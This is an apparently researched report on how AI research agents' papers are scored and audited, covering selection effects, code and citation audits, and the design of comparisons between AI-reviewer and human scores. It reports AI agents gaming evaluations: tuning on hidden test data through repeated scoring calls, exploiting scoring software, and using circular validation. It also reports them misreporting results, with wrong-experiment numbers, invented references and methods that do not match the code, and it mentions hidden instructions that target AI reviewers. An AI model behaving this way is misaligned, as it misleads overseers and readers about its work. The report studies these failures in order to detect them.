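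By the researchers' count, the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and implementation but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. This is partly because the system's instructions told the agent to leave the paper's central contribution alone. Revision also did little to improve novelty in *HLER*.

### When agents cannot see the score

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for signs that agents deliberately exploit their reviewers. They built 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific fields and ran each with eight combinations of model and agent software. An AI judge checked the code, logs and reports of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. On a sample of 50 runs, its agreement with human experts was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

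The judge found only one case of "review score hacking", and Fei and colleagues call it borderline. The agent had tested a classifier on data from its own simulation, whose key settings it had chosen itself, and presented the result as evidence that its method would be useful in real classrooms. It relied on a metric it had produced itself, but the researchers found no deliberate exploitation of the judge. They also point out that the agents never saw the judge's rubric. The finding is therefore weak evidence about systems that revise their papers against a reviewer's scores.

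Agents did try to raise their scores when they could see them. Thirty of the tasks had a numerical target, and in a run on one of them, an agent called the scoring service 128 times to find the settings with the highest accuracy on the hidden test data. Fei and colleagues conclude that this tuning produced most of the agent's apparent lead over the best published result. Choosing settings by their test accuracy inflates the score in the same way as choosing papers by a reviewer's score.

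Weak self-made tests were also common in the other tasks. In 69.0 per cent of the 800 runs, the agent relied on a shortcut or on circular validation, such as testing a model on its own synthetic data. In 68.1 per cent, it used a metric that did not match the research question. In 82.5 per cent, it identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but did not fix the flaw before delivering the work. Making the agent's own review score a condition for finishing might force some repairs, but Fei and colleagues warn that it would also give agents another score to game. They recommend checks that the agent does not control.

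### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the number of attempts and the mean and standard deviation of all their scores, which the system already has. A reader can then estimate the winning paper's quality by adding r × (winning score − mean) to the mean. In the example with 24 attempts, the estimate is 4 + 0.25 × 1.95, or about 4.5.

This remedy has two difficulties. First, developers have to decide what counts as an attempt, since a system may abandon ideas, crash during experiments or write several versions of one paper. Ding and colleagues recorded whether each system in their survey disclosed how it selected its results. Their two coders agreed less often on this than on which files the developers had released, so the disclosures are probably often unclear. Second, estimating the reliability requires human scores for a sample of the papers, including papers that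 were not selected.

Rescoring the winning paper with a held-out reviewer takes one more review and removes the whole excess if the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. If their errors are equally large but correlated, the share of the excess that remains equals the correlation. With the correlation of 0.21 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among AI judges, 0.3 of the 1.5 points would remain, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 0.7 points would. A model from another developer is a better second reviewer than another run of the same model, and it also avoids any bonus the first reviewer gives its own model family. The system's developers must publish the new score whatever it is. If they keep trying papers until the second reviewer also approves, that reviewer is no longer held out.

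Having people score a random sample of the system's papers is the most informative remedy, because it shows what the system typically produces. It also works when people, rather than an internal reviewer, would otherwise have chosen the papers. If the human scores of papers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten random papers has a standard error (its typical distance from the system's true average) of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 for three papers.

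A random sample would mainly burden its readers, because it would include more bad papers than a selected one. Developers could pay experts to read the sample instead of sending it to a workshop's referees. They could also automatically remove papers with missing figures or broken citations before drawing the sample, as long as they report how many they removed.

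## What code and data audits find behind the scores

A held-out reviewer or a panel of experts can correct for selection and leniency, but both usually read only the paper. If a system misreports an experiment consistently, the paper's text, tables and figures will agree, so a language model and a human referee can both judge the paper sound, and their agreement adds little evidence that it is.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), an analysis of how AI research and AI review adapt to each other, cites a test by Luo and colleagues of how well audits detect hidden faults in method. Some of the faults had arisen naturally, and the researchers had induced others. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time, on a balanced test set where guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when audits could use the files that the system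 had produced along the way. The same analysis cites *BadScientist*, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of deliberately fabricated papers, depending on how the researchers had set up the deception.

Human referees also miss faults that a database search would expose. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 citations invented by language models in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

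### The order of an audit

An auditor needs the code, the data, the bibliography and the logs the program wrote as it ran. The steps below begin with checks that a computer can largely do and end with one that needs knowledge of the field. Many of the examples come from *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which audited 75 machine-written papers from five systems.

1. Rerun the code on a clean machine, using only the released files. Five of the 15 programs from a system called AutoResearchClaw relied on helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them separately. This does not prove that the results were invented, but nobody could confirm them from what the system had delivered.
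2. Compare each reported number with the logs and the new run. One paper by The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, while the program it submitted as its solution scored 22.79. The auditors traced the higher figure to a different experiment. A program can also run without errors and still give the wrong numbers, as happened in an example from *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026). The auditor should also check which direction counts as better. The AI Scientist's diffusion paper, which its developers published as an example, called a worse result an improvement. A paper by another system, DeepScientist, made the same kind of mistake with a cost that it should have minimised, so that the worst result, 1035.1, looked like the best.
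3. Check that the test data do not appear in the training data, and that the system did not use them to tune its settings. The workshop paper that referees liked had a test set that overlapped with its training data by 57 per cent on the count of Yamada and colleagues.
4. Check that the method in the paper is the method in the code. One paper described a solver with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that never called a language model. This paper came from the auditors' own system, ScientistOne.
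5. Look up every citation, then check that the cited work supports the sentence that cites it. In DeepScientist's papers, 42 of 201 references did not exist.
6. Search for earlier work that already contains the idea, including under other names. The AI Scientist classed micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small portions of data, as a new idea.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, an automated auditor that compares a paper's claims with its code before running the code, which can save computing time when the mismatch is obvious. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 runnable systems and found that only 38 per cent report any method for checking novelty.

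### Failed experiments and familiar ideas in The AI Scientist

Beel and colleagues, who found that The AI Scientist's reviewer was harsh but missed the most serious faults, also examined the research behind the papers. They gave the system two starting ideas for saving energy in recommender systems, and it generated ten more. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system often cycled through faulty versions of the same program. All five failed experiments tested the system's own ideas, so half of those ideas never produced a result.

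The other seven experiments led to papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Some of the experiments that ran were also invalid. One tested e-fold cross-validation, which uses less computation than the standard method of estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The number of repetitions, e, was supposed to vary from 2 to 5, but the code kept it at 2. The system also did not rerun the standard method for comparison. In its results, e-fold looked better than the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because e-fold can only save energy while giving a similar estimate.

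Another paper reported making an algorithm more energy-efficient. Training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use had risen. The paper did not discuss the extra memory or whether a one-second difference was meaningful.

The system misjudged novelty because its search was shallow. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, by keyword up to ten times, reading the titles and abstracts of up to ten results each time. If it found no clear match, it labelled the idea as new. It gave that label to all twelve ideas, including the two starting ideas, which Beel and colleagues had taken from existing work. The database contained papers that used the exact term "e-fold cross-validation". The system had sometimes rejected an idea as not new in earlier trials, but it still gave the label far too easily.

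These results describe a system running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with one small dataset and a simple starting program that a third-year student wrote, so they are a poor guide to how often newer systems fail. Audits of 2026 systems still find wrong numbers and mismatched methods, but crashes seem to have become less of an obstacle.

### Counting faults across many papers

Meng and colleagues had five systems write 15 papers each, three on each of five computing problems, such as how to spread language models across graphics processors. All five systems used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The auditors reran each submitted program with the original scoring software, allowing for normal variation between runs. They looked up every reference, had a language model compare each paper's method with its code several times, and took the majority verdict. People confirmed every fault that the first three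 checks in the table reported, and a sample of the verdicts on methods. The auditors left one problem out of the score check because its results depended on the speed of the machine.

Separately, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer read the papers, searched the literature and scored them from 1 to 10.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Code broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched code | Average AI review score | Accepted by AI reviewer |
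|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 1.9 | 0 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 | 1 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 3.4 | 2 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 4.5 | 6 of 15 |

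Altogether, 18 of 60 scores did not reproduce, and 36 of 75 papers described a method that did not match the code. The AI reviewer accepted only nine papers, so it did not approve most of the faulty work. However, its two most frequent complaints were about missing comparisons with published methods and reliance on indirect measurements, not the faults found in the audit. It gave The AI Scientist-v2 and DeepScientist the same average rating, although one had mostly unreproducible scores and real references, and the other had mostly reproducible scores and many invented references.

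The review scores ranked the systems in the same order as the check of method against code. Careful systems may write papers that look more careful, and the AI reviewer's scores seem to reflect some of that difference. But Meng and colleagues do not match each paper's verdict to its faults, so the table cannot show how many of the nine accepted papers would have failed a check.

The comparison also favours the auditors' own system, ScientistOne. They designed it to trace every claim to its evidence, then tested all five systems on that ability. They had to adapt the other four to problems they were not built for, and they acknowledge that this distorts The AI Scientist-v2's figures for rule-breaking and for the match between method and code.

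Not every failed check is a sign of dishonesty. Seven scores from The AI Scientist-v2 did not reproduce. In four cases, the paper took its number from the wrong experiment. The auditors call this cherry-picking, although one of the four numbers was lower than the real score. In two more, the rerun switched off a tuning step that the original run had used. The last paper reported a different measure.

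In *FARS*, a larger study, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people do the checking. The system, also called FARS and made by the company Analemma, wrote 166 papers on AI research, and volunteers reviewed 140 of them. Reviewers used a form that followed ICLR's 2026 scale and had access to the code, logs and raw results. They were asked to check each paper's claims against those files for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations, unverifiable results and methods missing from the code.

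Reviewers reported such problems in 39 papers, or 27.9 per cent. The average rating was 3.17 out of 10. The highest score any paper received was 6, the acceptance threshold, which 17.7 per cent of reviews gave.

FARS used an automated gate to select research proposals, compared the numbers in each draft with the source files, checked references and reviewed the text for unsupported claims. Some papers that passed these checks still had integrity problems. Tang and colleagues do not publish an automated score for the finished papers, so a score gap cannot be calculated.

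Among reviews that gave a paper 0, 43.5 per cent reported an integrity problem, compared with 2.0 per cent of those that gave a 6. The same people rated the papers and checked the files, and a reviewer who finds an invented result will naturally lower the rating. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often papers rated highly by reviewers who read only the text would fail an audit, or to argue that a high score makes an audit unnecessary.

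SciIntegrity-Bench, which put AI systems in situations designed to tempt them into misconduct, found a higher rate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that 34.2 per cent of the benchmark's 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. Because the benchmark tests behaviour under pressure, this figure does not estimate the share of ordinary papers with faults.

### Two papers with working code and unsound conclusions

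In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Each paper's original authors, who had already spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

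The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to warn users of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, when changes in the data have made it less accurate. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for renting graphics processors.

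The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

On a six-point scale, the original authors gave the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). Their reasons concerned the choice of experiments and the conclusions:

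- The agent had picked the five personality traits by hand, with no principled reason for choosing them. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured success by counting words typical of that trait, which the reviewer called potentially circular. Its main result also conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique when the comparison was fair.
- The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that none could. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The alarm that the agent proposed instead was, in his view, either the same as one earlier method or a part of another. On artificial changes to the data its AUC was 0.76, but on real changes it was 0.60, where 0.50 is chance.

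Neither agent claimed that its final paper met the standard. Each had a separate AI reviewer that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and that never recommended acceptance despite repeated revisions. The reviewer's usual verdict was "Weak Reject", which was milder than the original authors' verdicts. If "Weak Reject" corresponds to 3 (borderline reject) on the authors' form, the internal scores were one to two points too high, although the decision was the same.

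The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool, was more generous. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Two other AI tools were far less favourable. One comment was that some results were based on a single run.

The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the original authors later named, including the hand-picked traits and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But the reviews listed these faults beside many small complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues caution that two bad papers cannot show whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

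The original authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of them also co-authored the study, and its core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team discloses this and has published the reviews. In a repeat of the TabPFN task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to make a novel contribution or run adequate experiments.

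### What audits miss and what they cost

An audit limited to code and numbers would probably have found little wrong with the TabPFN paper. The agent had run its experiments and supplied a script to reproduce the results, and the reviewer praised the paper's honesty. The paper failed because its conclusion went beyond its evidence and its method was not new. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of their main runs, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Assistant agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

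None of the six steps tests whether a correct and new result is worth having. In the FARS study, reviewers' overall ratings correlated at 0.74 with their marks for contribution and 0.65 with their marks for soundness. A system could therefore fix every fault an audit can find and still write papers that referees rightly reject.

Auditing is also slow compared with generating papers. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours at about 1,120 dollars each, including computing, and Beel and colleagues paid about six dollars in model fees per paper. The reviews by Kirgis and colleagues took experts days, so the study covered only two papers. Of the 583 people who volunteered to review FARS papers, the team selected 88, but only 55 submitted a review and 26 papers received none. Auditors can also do little when a developer withholds the logs.

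Auditors also disagree, even about questions that sound factual. In the ScientistOne study, a DeepScientist program rearranged data to exploit the scoring software, but this was ruled a violation in only two of the five AI judgements, so it passed under the majority rule. The three AutoResearchClaw references counted as invented were all the same real paper under a wrong title, which a more lenient auditor might have counted as a formatting error.

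The FARS figures suggest that human reviewers agree little more than chance would predict on which papers have integrity problems. One review in six reported a problem. At that rate, about 42 of the 140 papers would have received at least one report if reviewers had reported problems at random, and about 23 if reviewers of the same paper had always agreed. The actual number was 39. Some reviewers may have searched the files much more thoroughly than others, so a paper with a single clean review has not necessarily passed an audit.

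Automated auditors would be cheaper, but at the accuracy Luo and colleagues measured, they would raise many false alarms. If 28 per cent of papers had a fault, as in the FARS reviews, and an auditor classified both faulty and sound papers correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, more than a third of the papers it flagged would be sound.

Automated auditors can also miss results that were deliberately and consistently fabricated, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) acknowledges. If a system writes the same invented number into its log, results file and paper, all three will match. Rerunning the code exposes the fabrication only if the program computes the result. If the program just prints the invented number, someone has to read the code to find out.

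## How to run a comparison of internal and outside scores

Many of the comparisons so far were flawed before anyone read a paper, because someone had chosen the papers by score, adjusted the automated reviewer after seeing the result, or used different review forms for the internal and outside scores. A tester who needs a figure that others can trust should settle these choices in advance.

### Fix the reviewer and its scores

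The tester first writes down which version of the system produced the papers, which models wrote and reviewed them, the review prompt, the number of reviews per paper and the pass mark. Changing any of these can change the result. Vats and colleagues checked their reviewer on 650 ICLR papers before relying on it. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the reviewer's scores correlated at 0.571 with the mean human ratings, and it matched 76.2 per cent of the conference's decisions. With MiniMax M2.7, the figures were 0.48 and 67.2 per cent.

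The internal reviewer then scores every finished paper, and the tester gives a copy of the scores to someone outside the team before any person judges the work. Developers may prefer to keep adjusting the reviewer as human scores arrive. This can improve it, but they then need to test it on new papers. Otherwise, the internal and human scores will agree misleadingly well on the first set of papers and less well on the next.

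If the system revised its papers using its own reviewer, the tester should record that reviewer's score (the in-loop score) and the score of a held-out reviewer that the system did not use. When people agree with the held-out score but not the in-loop score, revision or selection is a likely cause of the gap, although one reviewer may be harsher than the other.

### Draw the papers at random

The papers should come from everything the system finished. A simple random draw is easiest to explain, but if the reviewer accepts one paper in ten, a draw of 30 will contain only about three accepted papers. The tester can instead sort the papers into bands by internal score, draw at random within each band, and weight each band by its share of the system's output. Without the weights, the average gap between internal and outside scores would be based on a different mix of papers from the one the system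 produces.

A biased sample is easy to detect because every paper already has an internal score. The sample's average score should be close to the average for all the papers. The papers that experts read at Agents4Science would have failed this check, since each had an average score of at least 4.0 and the average for all submissions was about 3.2.

Referees should not choose which papers they review. In the FARS study, volunteers chose the papers that interested them, with at most three reviewers per paper. Tang and colleagues report that 45 papers received one review, 48 received two and 47 received three. Sixteen papers had an average score of 6, the acceptance threshold, and 14 of those had only one review.

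Arithmetic explains much of that pattern. No reviewer gave more than a 6, so a paper with several reviews could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. But 17.7 per cent of all reviews gave a 6, so about 8 of the 45 single-review papers should have scored 6, and 14 did. The excess may be chance, or reviewers may have volunteered for papers on topics they liked. Assigning papers at random within each reviewer's field would rule out the second explanation.

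### Add human papers of known standing

Papers written by people show how the internal reviewer scores ordinary research. The set should include rejected papers so the tester can calculate a false positive rate. Decisions on old conference papers are public, but they may be in a model's training data. Recent papers avoid this problem, though the tester may have to wait for the decisions.

Average scores aren't enough for a comparison, as Zhang and colleagues show. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave Claude Code's papers about the same average score as typical human submissions to ICLR 2025. The tool gives no verdict, so the researchers read each review and labelled it as accepting or rejecting the paper. By those labels, the tool accepted 76 per cent of the human papers that ICLR had accepted, 52 per cent of those that ICLR had rejected, and only 41 per cent of Claude Code's papers.

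If a reviewer scores only the AI papers, people may compare its scores with another reviewer's scores for human papers. In a class blog post, Ghebremeskel, Goredema and colleagues compared the Stanford reviewer's average of 5.05 for FARS papers with human reviewers' averages for ICLR 2026, which were 4.21 for all submissions and 5.39 for accepted papers. This makes FARS look better than the typical submission. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford reviewer on both kinds of paper, it gave 102 FARS papers an average of 5.06, lower than the 5.34 it gave the rejected human papers.

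The human papers should also cover the quality range of the machine-written ones. Tang and colleagues report that the Stanford reviewer gave FARS papers an average of 5.00, while people gave them 3.23, a gap of about 1.8 points. For rejected ICLR papers, the gap was only 0.3, but people had given those papers an average of 5.02. The larger gap for FARS papers could therefore be due to their lower quality, to their being machine-written, or to both. Including human papers that people rate at about 3 would show whether the reviewer overrates weak human work by as much.

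### Use one form and hide the authors

People and the internal reviewer should fill in the same form, with the same label for each score. FARS adapted ICLR's standards in its form, asking reviewers not to penalise short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a full contribution. An adapted form suits the system's work better, while an unchanged one allows comparison with conference averages. If people and the internal reviewer use different forms, there will usually be a gap between their scores on human-written papers too.

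It is harder to hide from reviewers that a machine wrote a paper. FARS's reviewers knew that its papers were machine-written, and their instructions told them not to assume good faith. Those instructions make sense for finding invented results, but they may have lowered the scores. If the set mixes human and machine papers, the tester can tell reviewers that some are machine-written without saying which. Reviewers who know nothing about the experiment would behave more naturally, but deceiving them needs a stronger ethical justification.

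The tester should put all the papers into one template and remove system names and unusual file details. After scoring, referees can guess whether a person or a machine wrote each paper. If the papers they attribute to machines score lower regardless of who actually wrote them, prejudice may have contributed to the gap, although referees may also guess that a paper is machine-written because it is weak.

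Human referees may also use AI. In the FARS study, referees disclosed using a language model in 74.5 per cent of reviews, mostly to polish text and summarise. If a model also influenced their scores, the referees and the internal reviewer would seem to agree more than they do. The tester should therefore ask referees to score each paper before using a language model.

### Review each paper more than once and audit some

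With a fixed budget, one review per paper covers the most papers but doesn't show how much referees disagree. Measuring disagreement requires at least two reviews per paper, and a third helps when the first two differ widely.

An audit needs only a random subsample. If all 20 papers in a subsample pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of the system's papers have faults that the audit can detect. The referees should not do the audit, because what they find would affect the scores they give.

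The tester also has to define a fault beforehand. FARS's reviewers formally reported an integrity problem in 16.7 per cent of reviews, but when Tang and colleagues used a language model to count reviews that described any problem on the audit list, the figure was 44.0 per cent. Reviewers had treated many design problems as ordinary weaknesses, so an audit with a broader definition could more than double the fault rate without any change in the papers.

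### How many papers

For each paper, the tester subtracts the average human score from the internal score. The precision of the mean gap depends on the number of papers and on how much these differences vary. If their standard deviation is 1.5 points, the 95 per cent interval for the mean is:

| Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±3.7 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 |
| 15 | ±0.8 |
| 30 | ±0.6 |
| 71 | ±0.4 |

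With three papers, a measured gap of two points would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from −1.7 to +5.7.

The tester can work backwards from the smallest gap that matters:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / gap)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80 per cent power. For a half-point gap, n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.5)², or about 71 papers. A one-point gap takes about 18. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small, and adding two papers corrects this.

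A comparison needs about 142 machine-written papers and 142 human-written ones to show that the reviewer is half a point more generous to the machine-written papers, because the gap between its scores and outside scores is uncertain for both groups. Several write-ups of one idea provide less information than the same number of unrelated papers.

The number of reviews per paper affects the standard deviation. In the FARS study, the highest and lowest ratings of the same paper differed by 2.0 points on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, a single review typically lies about 1.4 points from a large panel's average. If the 1.5 in the formula assumes three reviews per paper, using only one would raise it to about 1.9. The tester would then need 113 papers instead of 71, but only 113 reviews instead of 213.

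For estimating the mean gap alone, adding papers is therefore more efficient than adding reviews per paper. Two reviews for each of 82 papers, 164 in total, would give the same power and also measure how much the referees disagree.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Random errors in human scores widen the interval around the mean gap but do not shift the gap itself. They do lower the correlation between internal and human scores, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

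observed r = true r × √(R_internal × R_human)

Each R is a reliability, as in the selection formula. The true r is the correlation the tester would see if neither the internal nor the outside scores contained random error.

For example, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, the Stanford reviewer's web page, reports that for ICLR 2025 reviews, the scores of two human referees correlated at 0.41, and the AI's score correlated at 0.42 with one human's. If we take 0.41 as the reliability of a human score, even a perfect reviewer would correlate with a single referee at only √0.41, or 0.64. Dividing 0.42 by 0.64 gives about 0.66, the AI's estimated correlation with the average score of a very large panel, compared with 0.64 for a single referee. This suggests that the AI ranks papers about as well as one referee does, although the formula is only approximate for the rank correlations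 on that page.

If one review has reliability R, averaging k reviews raises the reliability to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). The table shows the highest correlation that a perfect reviewer could reach with the average. Its lower reliability, 0.18, is the correlation Baumann and colleagues found between two referees across ICLR 2026.

| Human reviews per paper | One review's reliability is 0.18 | One review's reliability is 0.41 |
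|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The corrected correlation depends heavily on which reliability the tester uses. If the papers in the test by Vats and colleagues had four reviews each, the observed correlation of 0.571 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.67 with the higher reliability and 0.84 with the lower one. The tester should therefore measure the reliability of their own referees and publish the uncorrected correlation too. With 71 papers, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.18 to 0.58, so the correlation remains uncertain even when the mean gap is fairly precise.

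### What to report

A published comparison should include at least these five items:

- The mean gap and its 95 per cent interval, separately for machine-written and human-written papers.
- The rank correlation between internal and human scores, with the number of human reviews per paper and how well those reviews agreed.
- The false positive rate, and the number of human-rejected papers behind it.
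- The number of attempts per reported paper, including abandoned ones.
- The models that wrote and reviewed the papers, and whether the reviewer was in-loop or held-out.

Agreement between AI reviewers can't replace the second item. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) used three language models to score 75 papers from five systems. Gemini's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.907, which they take as validating automated evaluation. As at Agents4Science, shared errors could explain much of the agreement, as could differences in quality between the systems, whose average scores ranged from 1.00 to 2.47 on a five-point scale.

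### One claim checked against the list

Meng and colleagues report that an AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, accepted 6 of 15 ScientistOne papers, or 40 per cent, "tripling the best baseline". They also report that the best of the three papers on each of the five tasks averaged 6.6 out of 10, and that ScholarPeer accepted four of these five.

| Item | What accompanies the claim |
|---|---|
| Mean gap with interval | None, because no people scored the papers |
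| Rank correlation with people | None |
| False positive rate | None |
| Attempts per reported paper | Three papers per task, with the average of all 15 beside the best of three |
| Author and reviewer models | Both were versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Meng and colleagues report their attempts well. They say that 16 of the 75 runs across all systems needed a restart after technical failures, and that they restarted none to improve a score. They also give both averages, which show that picking the best of three raised ScientistOne's score from 4.5 to 6.6. If ScholarPeer's scores had a reliability of 0.25, the selection formula would attribute about 1.6 of those 2.1 points to luck. The scores did vary, with three papers on one task receiving 1, 3 and 8.

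Without human scores or a false positive rate, a reader can't use the 40 per cent to estimate how many of the papers a conference would accept. It is also an imprecise estimate of how often ScholarPeer would accept the system's papers, with a 95 per cent interval from about 16 to 68 per cent. The next-best system had 2 of 15 papers accepted. If both systems' papers were equally likely to be accepted, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five.

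Using Gemini as both author and reviewer matters less for comparing the systems, because all five used the same author model and any scoring bias toward Gemini-written papers should have helped them about equally. The average scores, 4.5 for ScientistOne and 3.4 for the next-best system, therefore support the narrower claim that ScholarPeer rated ScientistOne's papers higher than the other systems' papers.

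### Consent, workload and conference rules

A tester who wants referees from a conference has to follow its rules on machine-written text. For 2026, ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. It also holds them responsible for the model's output and forbids false claims and invented data. Submitting machine-written papers secretly would break the disclosure rule, but telling the referees which papers these are would undo the blinding. The tester can instead tell the organisers and ask them not to identify the papers to the referees, as Yamada and colleagues did at the 2025 workshop.

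ICML's 2026 call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, lets authors use language models "to assist in writing or research". That wording does not clearly cover a paper that a system wrote entirely, so a tester should ask ICML before submitting one. ICML also rejects papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The tester should search for them whatever the venue's rules, because they could also raise the internal score. Bianchi and colleagues found two submissions to Agents4Science that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers.

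Rules on referees' use of language models also affect the comparison. ICLR 2026 permits language models for writing reviews. At ICML 2026, authors chose between referees who could use them to understand papers and polish reviews and referees who could not use them at all. The second group is a better human baseline, but not a fully reliable one. ICML put watermarks in its PDFs to detect violations, flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

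Disclosures of AI use should be more specific than "AI-assisted". Agents4Science asked authors to estimate the share of AI work in each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. A tester can collect the same estimates to confirm that the sample contains work the system did by itself.

Referees' workload limits how many reviews a conference can supply for a comparison. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 referees for 2026, or about 4.2 each. The 164 reviews in the two-review design would be the full load of about 39 referees, and adding an equal set of human papers would double that. Anyone running a large comparison should therefore recruit and pay their own experts. As a rough guide to the time needed, the scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues spent nearly six hours per paper.

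A tester who recruits experts directly can also ask them at the start for permission to publish their reviews. Tang and colleagues asked after the FARS reviews were complete, and had to withhold six of them.
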